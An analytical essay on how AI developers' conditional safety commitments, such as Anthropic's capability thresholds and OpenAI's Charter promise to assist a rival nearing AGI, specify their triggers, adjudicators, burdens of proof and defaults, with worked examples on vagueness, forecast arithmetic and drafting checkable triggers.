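# Specifying triggers and adjudicators for AI developers' conditional commitments

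## Conditional commitments and their working parts

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if a stated condition is met. AI developers have made many of them. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Since 2023, Anthropic has published a policy that ties stricter safeguards to its models' capabilities. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the usual form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and discloses being married to Anthropic's president.

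Conditional commitments appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. People who expect dangerous models next year can expect protections then, while those who think such models are decades away give up little beyond the cost of running tests. But the protections don't take effect until someone determines that the condition has been met. If the condition is loosely worded and the developer makes that determination, the developer can keep concluding for years, perhaps in good faith, that it has not been met.

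### Safety frameworks, AGI and the bodies above the companies

Most of these promises appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies linking levels of AI capability to safeguards. The levels that serve as triggers are called capability thresholds. Common ones concern help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) warned that implementation can be mixed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and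 to comply with it.

Crossing a threshold does not have to trigger a fixed set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as its latest version on December 2, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

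AGI is a much less settled trigger than any of these. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, lists three conflicting definitions alongside that one: one based on how efficiently a system learns, one on its profile of cognitive abilities, and one on how far it speeds up research. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term began in technical papers and its meaning has since shifted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. A test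 might not have settled the argument, because scores can depend on how the model is run. On one benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Both companies also have a body that is meant to look beyond profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation and oversees the business. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as a board of directors. It set up the Trust as a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company and a say in choosing its directors. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, make the routine decisions about risk and then inform the board and the Trust.

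### One promise taken apart

Suppose a developer called Halden publishes this commitment: "If one of our models can break into a well-defended company network without human help, we will not sell it until we have working safeguards." The *trigger* is the condition that brings the promise into force, here a model's ability to break into such a network without human help. The *promised action* is to withhold that model from sale until Halden has working safeguards. Many drafters would specify only these two parts, but judging whether Halden has kept its word requires knowing four more things.

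The *evidence* comes from a practice network that Halden's engineers build and let the model attack twenty times. The model gets in three times, but on two of those runs, and no others, it had a password because of a setup mistake. That leaves one success in eighteen clean attempts, on a network that may be easier or harder to break into than a real one.

A gap like this between the evidence and the trigger is normal. In Karnofsky's example, the trigger is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (for instance, above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A decisive experiment would require people to make and release the weapon, so developers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes or, far more often, simple question-and-answer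 tests. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is near rather than waiting until it is clearly present.

Someone must then decide whether one success in eighteen meets the condition. That person or body is the *adjudicator*. Halden's sentence names no adjudicator, so in practice Halden decides. This is self-assessment, in which the developer that made the promise also judges whether it applies.

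The answer will depend heavily on the *burden of proof*, which determines which side must prove its case and how strongly. If a critic must show that the model can break in, Halden will reply that one lucky run proves little, but the same run would nearly defeat its case if Halden had to show that the model cannot. Anthropic took on the burden itself in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which required it to find a model's capabilities "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds before releasing the model under its ordinary safeguards.

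The *default* is what happens if the adjudicator gives no answer or the evidence is unclear. Suppose Halden's security team wants two more months of tests, but the launch is in two weeks. If no answer means the promise does not apply, Halden sells the model on schedule and so benefits from slow testing. If no answer means the promise does apply, Halden waits and has good reason to speed up the tests.

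The promised action raises all the questions above again, because Halden may sell the model once it has "working" safeguards, and somebody must judge whether they work. Halden also has not promised to stop using the model internally.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and open discretion

A badly worded trigger can fail in three ways, and each needs a different fix. Anthropic's automated-research threshold, which covers AI that replaces the company's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress, has had all three problems at one time or another.

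A phrase is ambiguous when it has two or more meanings. *Contract Principles for Business Litigation*, by Adams and Khosrovani, retells the classic legal case from 1864, in which a buyer and a seller agreed on cotton to arrive from Bombay on a ship called Peerless, but there were two ships of that name. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also contained an ambiguous phrase, "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling the productivity of researchers. These meanings are very different, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

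Version 3.1 settled on capabilities, and the current version gives the arithmetic. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double pace brings two normal years of progress, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Vagueness differs from ambiguity. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* puts it. The word "child" is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean a son or daughter of any age, or a young person, and the second meaning is vague because no particular birthday ends childhood. A speaker can remove the ambiguity just by explaining which meaning was intended, but to remove the vagueness somebody has to draw a line that ordinary language does not contain, such as the eighteenth birthday. In the automated-research threshold,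 Anthropic asks whether a doubling of progress is "substantially attributable" to automation. More measurement might establish what fraction of the doubling is due to automation, but it would not settle whether a third or a half counts as substantial.

A capability threshold can be hard to apply because evidence is thin or because its wording is vague, and the first problem is easily mistaken for the second. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, it wrote that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the matter either. This is a shortage of evidence rather than ambiguity in the strict sense, since nobody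 was torn between two meanings. Better experiments would reduce that shortage, but they would not clarify vague words in the threshold, such as "significantly help".

Adams Drafting's *Sources of Uncertainty in Contract Language* calls vagueness "an essential drafting tool, when used with restraint", but condemns ambiguity outright. Garner, a writer on legal language, classes "reasonable" and "substantial" as vague rather than ambiguous. Lawyers use such words because they cannot foresee every case, and the parties to a contract can usually ask a court what was reasonable. Often no court can rule on an AI developer's voluntary promise, so the developer decides what the vague words in it mean.

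Open discretion arises when the text leaves the choice to someone. Anthropic's current wording begins "We will consider this threshold to be met if we determine" and then lists the tests. Read literally, the trigger is Anthropic's own determination. If the pace of progress doubled and nobody at the company determined that it had, the threshold would formally remain unmet. More precise tests do not remove this problem. One test, whether AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, is fairly exact, but it also depends on Anthropic's determination. To narrow the discretion, a drafter has to name a different adjudicator, or require the existing one to answer by a certain date and give reasons.

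### Missed triggers, false alarms and who pays

An adjudicator can make two kinds of error. In a *missed trigger*, it finds that the condition has not been met when it has. In a *false alarm*, it finds that the condition has been met when it has not. With the same evidence, reducing one error means accepting more of the other. Halden will sometimes hold back a harmless model if it treats a single break-in as enough, and will sometimes sell a dangerous one if it requires ten in twenty.

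Anthropic may already have missed a trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found it "plausible" that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past the company's early-warning threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so if Anthropic did miss the trigger, the miss probably did little harm.

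The stricter safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 are a possible example of a false alarm. Anthropic has said it applied them even when it could not tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, so some of those models may not have needed them. It says the burden on its operations was reasonable but may not be at higher capability levels. A developer can err on the side of caution when the burden is small, but it is harder to count on it to do so when the promised action is to stop selling.

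The two errors also harm different people. When an adjudicator misses a safety trigger, the public bears most of the risk, while the developer keeps its revenue and competitive position. After a false alarm, the developer loses sales and time, and its customers go without the product. A false alarm may also do wider harm. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, but it has some merit.

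Even an honest adjudicator may wait for stronger evidence if it bears only part of the loss from a missed trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a missed trigger a loss of 9, and let *p* be the probability that the condition has been met. Saying yes has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and saying no has an expected loss of 9*p*, so someone who counts both losses in full says yes once *p* passes 10%. A developer that bears the whole loss from a false alarm but only a ninth of the loss from a missed trigger compares 1 − *p* with *p*. Given the same evidence, it says yes only once *p* passes 50%.

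The first thing to ask about any adjudicator is what it gains or loses by its answer, since any gain or loss makes it an interested party. With safety promises, the developer's interest usually favours answering that the trigger has not yet been met. Developers do sometimes act against their commercial interest. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. On November 30, 2026, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. But a promise is weak if it relies on developers acting against their interest every time.

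A developer can also have an incentive to say that a threshold has been met. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed its determination that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the disclosure came in an amendment to the company's prospectus, a document written for people deciding whether to buy its shares, some of whom may well have read it as good news.

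Under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI reached AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced that trigger with a fixed term. On September 3, 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. When one asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement.

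## OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, read term by term

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, OpenAI said it feared a race towards AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". In the assist clause, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close" to AGI "before we do". OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", but said "a typical triggering condition might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

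In 2019, as Microsoft prepared to invest in OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who worked there and now runs Anthropic, gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the clause. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. This account, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, draws partly on Amodei's notes. They write that Altman denied the provision existed until a colleague confirmed it to him. Altman says he does not remember this.

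OpenAI could still have kept its promise without a merger, by closing its own AGI effort and lending its researchers to the rival. But the veto let an investor with a large stake in OpenAI's success block a merger, the most complete form of assistance, even if everyone agreed that the trigger had been met.

### Seven phrases and nobody to interpret them

Each of the seven phrases below can fairly be read narrowly or broadly. OpenAI named nobody in the Charter to choose between the readings. In practice OpenAI chooses, because it is the company that would have to act.

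The term "value-aligned" doesn't specify whose values count. The narrowest reading requires a project to share OpenAI's mission and to have bound itself to put that mission above profit, which would exclude most commercial labs. The widest requires only that the project sincerely want AGI to benefit everyone, and nearly every lab would say that it does. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. If OpenAI's leaders still think so, they could exclude Google on this term alone, and nobody has the job of overruling them.

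"Safety-conscious" can describe an attitude or a record. A published safety framework would be enough under the loosest reading, and many developers already have one. The strictest reading would require the project to have safeguards that work and to have given something up for safety, for instance by delaying a product. OpenAI also didn't say who would inspect the rival's safeguards or whether the rival must be more careful than OpenAI. The second omission is serious because giving researchers and computing power to a less careful rival would defeat the purpose of the promise.

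Read narrowly, "project" means a separate team whose one goal is to build AGI, but it could also mean a whole company or a government programme. The difference matters for Google DeepMind, because an adjudicator might consider the team value-aligned but have doubts about the company that owns it, and any help for the team would also help the owner. The Charter doesn't specify who would decide which of the two to assess.

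"Comes close" could refer to time or to the amount of work left. A rival might be one discovery away from AGI and have no idea when that discovery will come. On the narrowest reading, the rival must have a working system that already does most of what the definition requires, while on the widest, a credible forecast of success within a few years is enough. OpenAI's two-year example suggests that it had time in mind. Someone would still have to decide what counts as close, and OpenAI did not assign that task to anyone.

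"Before we do" is ambiguous because it can attach to either of two verbs. It can mean that the rival *comes close* before OpenAI comes close, or that the rival is close to *building* AGI before OpenAI builds it. Suppose OpenAI gets within two years of AGI in January, a rival does the same in March, and by June the rival is well ahead. On the first reading, which is the narrowest, the promise can never apply to that rival, because OpenAI came close first. On the second, it applies in June. On a still wider reading, the rival only has to come close at some point before OpenAI finishes, even if OpenAI is leading. It would be odd for the leader to join the runner-up, though perhaps not if the aim is to end the race.

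On all three readings, the promise lapses once OpenAI itself has AGI. If Brockman's September 2026 remark that AGI had arrived is taken literally, rivals could no longer trigger the clause, and no independent judge had to agree with him first.

The phrase "case-by-case agreements" leaves unclear when OpenAI's duty begins. On a narrow reading, OpenAI owes nothing until both companies have signed, so either could block the promise by rejecting the terms. On a wide reading, OpenAI must stop competing as soon as the trigger is met, and the agreements settle only practical matters such as how many researchers to lend. Tech Brew describes the clause as requiring OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival, which goes further than the published text. If the two companies disagreed about how much help OpenAI owed, they would have no one to settle the dispute.

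Finally, "a typical triggering condition might be" can introduce either a standard or an example. If the two-year test is a standard, OpenAI should at least explain itself when a rival passes and OpenAI does not assist. The test binds nobody if it is only an example. The wording could also count against OpenAI, since a rival with a 30% chance of success might qualify in an atypical case. Again, nobody is assigned to decide which cases are typical.

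### A better-than-even chance in the next two years

The two-year test is the only part of the clause with numbers in it, so it should be the easiest to apply. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given a usable forecast for "minimal AGI", his term for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In an earlier interview, he put the odds at 50% by 2028 (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

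Legg's forecast covers a little over thirteen months, and OpenAI's test covers twenty-four. To stretch one to the other, assume that the chance is the same every month. A 65% chance of success leaves a 35% chance of failure after 13.2 months, which works out at about 7.6% a month. Over two years the chance of success is then

1 − 0.35^(24/13.2) ≈ 0.85.

If the monthly chance is rising, the two-year figure is higher still.

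That 85% is the chance that *anyone* succeeds, but the clause concerns a single rival. If four leading labs, including OpenAI, are equally likely to succeed first, each has a chance of about 21%, well below the even odds in OpenAI's example. To reach even odds, a single rival would have to be the winner in about 59% of the cases in which anyone succeeds.

However, OpenAI wrote of a chance of "success", and a lab can succeed without being first. If the four labs' results were independent, each would have about a 38% chance of building minimal AGI within two years. If the labs copy each other quickly, so that all four build it within a few months of one another, each lab's chance approaches 85%. All three rivals would then pass the test, although OpenAI promised to assist "this project", in the singular. The same forecast therefore gives one rival a chance anywhere from 21% to nearly 85%, depending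 on what "success" means and how closely the labs follow one another.

The definition of AGI matters even more. Legg reserves "full AGI" for systems that cover the whole range of human cognition, including devising new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. For full AGI to arrive by December 2028, minimal AGI would have had to exist by December 2025. The Charter's definition, based on economically valuable work, falls between minimal and full AGI. It requires more than typical human performance, but a system could meet it without matching Einstein.

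The choice of forecaster also matters. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, now expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Both men come from a lab that OpenAI might one day have to assist, which gives them a possible conflict of interest, but they may still be better guides than neutral forecasters. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months would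 arrive in six to eighteen. The table applies the slow end of that correction to Legg by tripling his timeline, and treats Hassabis's two to three years as the point at which the odds of AGI are even.

| Forecast | Anyone succeeds within two years | One of four equal labs gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | 85% | 21% |
| Legg, minimal AGI, timeline three times as long | 47% | 12% |
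| Hassabis, human-level cognition | 37–50% | 9–13% |
| Legg, full AGI | near zero | near zero |

Every figure in the last column is well below one half. OpenAI could say in good faith that no rival has passed its test, provided that "success" means reaching AGI first and that no lab has a commanding lead. That would be much harder to say if "success" means building minimal AGI at all. An honest adjudicator would have to settle the definition, the forecaster and the meaning of "success" before calculating any probabilities, because a dishonest one could choose all three to get the answer they wanted.

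### Five conditions at once

The two-year test covers only part of the trigger. Five of the phrases are conditions that must all hold: the rival must be value-aligned, be safety-conscious, be a project, come close, and do so before OpenAI. Suppose a fairly sympathetic adjudicator would find each condition met with probability 0.7. If the findings are independent, the chance that the adjudicator finds all five met is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 0.9 each, it is 59%. Each condition needs a probability of about 0.87 for the trigger to have an even chance of being met.

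These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how an adjudicator would rule on any of the terms. The findings probably aren't independent either, because someone who thinks a rival is value-aligned will tend to think it is safety-conscious too. That raises the combined probability, but never above the probability of the least likely condition. A developer that wants to avoid acting needs to successfully dispute only one of the five conditions, and it can choose the one with the weakest evidence. A later section redrafts the clause with fewer and plainer conditions.

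### The argument that Anthropic already qualifies

In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started". In passages that thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz wrote in 2026 that under the Charter this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to stop competing with other companies and start working with them. They did not say in those passages which company OpenAI should help. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, and events since then have strengthened the case for it.

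The case draws on Anthropic's conduct and OpenAI's own statements. Amodei fought to keep the clause when he was at OpenAI, which suggests that the two companies at least started from similar values. Anthropic can cite its pause on releasing new advanced models as a sign that it is safety-conscious even to its own disadvantage. It determined in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, and a lab that expects AI to double the pace of its progress can plausibly say that it is close to AGI. Leaders in the field expect some form of AGI within two or three years. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Altman promptly supported Amodei's September essay calling on the industry to slow down. OpenAI wrote the clause for a race that left too little time for safety, and its chief executive now seems to agree that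 such a race is under way.

OpenAI's best reply relies on the words "before we do". Anthropic may well be close to AGI, but it is hard to show that it would finish first, and OpenAI has at least as bold a view of its own position. The forecast arithmetic also gives OpenAI some support, since each rival would have about a 21% chance of winning a roughly equal race. This point is weaker because it depends on reading "success" as victory. OpenAI could also argue that Anthropic's threshold is weak evidence about AGI, because the determination was based partly on expectations about future models.

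Another reply is that joining a rival would itself be dangerous. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI also pledged in the Charter to avoid enabling uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power. If OpenAI used its staff and computers to help Anthropic, the frontier would have one fewer independent lab. This worry is reasonable, but it is a reason not to have made the promise and has no bearing on whether the trigger has been met. OpenAI put the promise to assist a rival in the same document as the pledge about concentrating power.

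Altman seems to have moved away from the promise in practice. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 he told staff about three possible ways to develop superintelligence safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) gives a fuller account in Chinese. Altman preferred an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second option was a merger of the main labs, which is fairly close to what Amodei called "merge and assist". The third, which Altman opposed, was for one company to get so far ahead that it could stop the rest. But he also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree. The 2018 promise was to give up that position once a suitable rival came close, whether or not anyone else did the same.

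Competition law is also an obstacle. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. An agreement between two leading labs that one will stop competing with the other looks at least as exposed to legal challenge. OpenAI would run less risk by halting its own AGI work without any agreement, but it would then have kept only its promise to stop competing, not its promise to assist the rival.

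The labs have started to cooperate on a smaller scale. OpenAI disclosed in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Days earlier, Altman had told Oreskovic (2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*) that the industry should put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks. OpenAI could describe the joint safety work as a kind of assistance, but it promised both to assist and to stop competing, and it has not stopped competing.

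Anthropic's case is respectable, but it does not show that the trigger has been met. Under the wording, OpenAI can say "not yet" in good faith, and it probably still could if Anthropic were somewhat further ahead.

### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn the clause, which was still in the Charter on its website in August 2026. But on April 26, 2026, the company published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of what guides its work. None of its five principles includes a promise to assist a rival, an omission Euronews (2026) noticed at once. The closest Altman comes to one is saying he expects that OpenAI will at times need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He gave no trigger for this and did not offer to stop competing.

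In the same document, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Yet he did not mention the Charter, so a reader cannot tell whether the new principles replace the old promise or whether it still applies. OpenAI could have said in one sentence whether it was keeping or dropping the clause.

The strongest evidence that the promise survives comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed only after the company accepted a list of conditions. The summary accompanying 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the Charter, including the "stop and assist" commitment, as still binding. Whitmer had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, so he had reason to look closely at what survived, but he also has an interest in a strong reading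 of the result.

The word "binding" doesn't specify who could enforce the promise. According to the summary, the attorneys general can now sue OpenAI for breaking its written agreements with them, and shareholders with a combined stake of at least 2% would have a better chance than before of winning a suit over the neglect of safety for profit. Neither route was designed for the assist clause. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but halting a release is different from helping a competitor. If the assist clause did reach a court, the judge would first have to decide what OpenAI meant in 2018 by "comes close" and "before we do".

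## Writing a trigger that can be checked

A drafter can spare a later judge most of the work of interpretation by defining what meets the condition before anyone knows whom the definition will favour. But precise wording takes expert time, and a precisely worded trigger can still specify the wrong condition.

### Five steps, using Halden's promise

Halden promised not to sell a model that "can break into a well-defended company network without human help" until it had working safeguards. Making that condition checkable takes five steps, which must be done in order because each choice depends on the one before.

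Writing a trigger starts with naming the event that matters. Halden worries that customers will use its model to rob or sabotage real companies. The commitment should say so, even though nobody will measure this directly, because an adjudicator who doesn't know a condition's purpose can't tell when the condition no longer serves it.

The next step is to choose what somebody will observe. Halden can't let its model attack real companies, so it needs a measurable proxy. It could count real intrusions traced to the model, but only after the harm has happened. Break-ins on a practice network can be counted earlier but are less realistic.

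A checkable trigger also specifies the source and date of the data: who builds the network, which version is used, who runs the attempts, how much computing power the model gets, and when. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on one benchmark came from differences in setup alone. Tests can be too frequent as well as too rare. Anthropic used to allow three months of improvements to a trained model before a full reassessment. In October 2024 it extended this to six months, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones.

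The fourth step is to set the level, which must specify the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and an 88% chance in twenty. Developers can check the proposed level by applying it to past models. If it would have stopped several that turned out harmless, or let through one that caused trouble, it is probably wrong. Whether to add a safety margin is a separate decision.

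Last, list the borderline cases with their answers. Halden's own tests produced one, when a setup mistake exposed a password.

| Borderline case | Halden's answer |
|---|---|
| The model uses a password exposed by a setup mistake | Doesn't count; the tester repeats the attempt |
| A person restarts the model after a crash but gives no advice | Counts as unaided |
| The model reaches staff email but not the servers | Counts, since a thief could use the email |
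| Twenty copies of the model work together | Counts, since customers can run twenty copies |
| The model succeeds only after extra training | Counts if customers can do that training |

The condition might now read "if the model breaks into version 2 of the test network, unaided, in at least two of twenty attempts run by the named tester in the thirty days before launch". This is clumsier than the original, but two strangers could apply it and get the same answer.

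No list covers everything, so the drafter also has to decide whether unlisted cases count. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when defining the work that a cap on computing power should cover. They wanted a definition that would hold up even if companies relabelled their activities, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both aims, but they exclude some work, partly so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety. They prefer wrongly counting harmless work to wrongly excusing work that speeds up AI. Each exclusion gives companies another label to argue over, and Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping some, including the one for narrow safety work, if the definition proves hard to adjudicate.

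### When a precise rule is worth the cost

The legal economist Louis Kaplow set out the usual way of thinking about the choice between rules and standards in a 1992 article, *Rules versus Standards*. He distinguished them by when someone decides exactly what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the lawmaker sets the limit before anyone drives. A ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, because drivers have to guess what counts as excessive and a court decides afterwards. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, but less work each time someone applies it or tries to predict how a court will.

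The choice therefore depends largely on how often people will use the provision. Suppose a precise trigger takes 100 days of expert work to write and 2 days to apply each time, while a loose one takes 10 days to write and 20 to apply. After *n* uses the totals are 100 + 2*n* and 10 + 20*n* days, which are equal at *n* = 5. A developer that checks a capability threshold for every new model will soon pass five uses. Kaplow also counts the people who consult a law to plan their own conduct. This weakens the case for leaving the assist clause as a standard, even though it might need only one ruling ever, because OpenAI's staff, investors and rivals could have used a clear answer many times since 2018.

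Kaplow also pointed out that a rule need not be simple. When people complain that a rule is crude and covers the wrong cases, the rule is often just too short. A longer rule that settles more borderline cases fits better but takes more work to draft.

Kaplow assumed that a court or similar official would fill in the standard later. That assumption fails for many AI promises, because under self-assessment the developer fills it in, when it knows exactly what it stands to lose from each answer. This is a reason to do the extra work of writing a rule even where Kaplow's analysis would favour a standard.

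Rapid change is a reason not to fix tests in advance. Anthropic stopped doing so in October 2024 because it thought tests specified in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In the same revision, it weakened its trigger for models that can replicate and adapt on their own, so that reaching that level no longer automatically required stricter safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first chose, didn't call for those safeguards. It may well have been right, but it had a financial interest in that conclusion because it would have had to pay for the safeguards.

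### Profits as a trigger

Financial triggers are the easiest to check because accountants already track money. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. It describes a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI. The proposal makes this vague standard checkable by measuring profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

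World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a trigger set at 1% of it would apply at about $1.2 trillion of annual profit, far more than any company has ever made. A threshold set as a share of output also rises with inflation and growth, unlike the fixed $100 billion in profits that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used to define AGI.

A firm has some control over its own profit, which weakens a trigger based on profit. It can book income in a subsidiary that never signed the promise, or spend everything it earns on research and show no profit, however much its AI has changed the economy. A drafter can narrow these gaps by covering the whole corporate group, naming an accounting standard, and stating which published estimate of world output to use, since statisticians revise their estimates.

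Profit is a suitable trigger for the Windfall Clause because the clause is a promise about money. It would be a poor trigger for a safety promise, because a model can be dangerous before anyone has sold it, and a company that keeps its most capable model for internal use might never report any revenue from it.

### Test scores and the perplexity proposal

A test score is closer to what a safety promise is about, but tests become less useful as models improve. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. By March 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%. Researchers later estimated that around 6% of the questions contained errors, so the best models' scores soon had almost no room to differ. A trigger of "90% on MMLU" would have seemed remote in 2020 and meant little a few years later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI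 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that has lasted longer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

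Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the four tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and turning it upside down gives a perplexity of 4. On average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. For *N* tokens,

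perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the *loss*. *Pretraining loss* is the loss of a model that has finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and no model can score lower, so these figures must be logarithms of perplexity. If a developer set a trigger at "perplexity 0.8" and meant it literally, no model could meet it. The base of the logarithm also matters, because a logarithm of 0.8 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.2 in base *e* and about 1.7 in base 2.

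Pachocki suggests that labs agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On November 30 Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They did say that this limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. So the proposal has an observable but lacks a level, a named source and an adjudicator.

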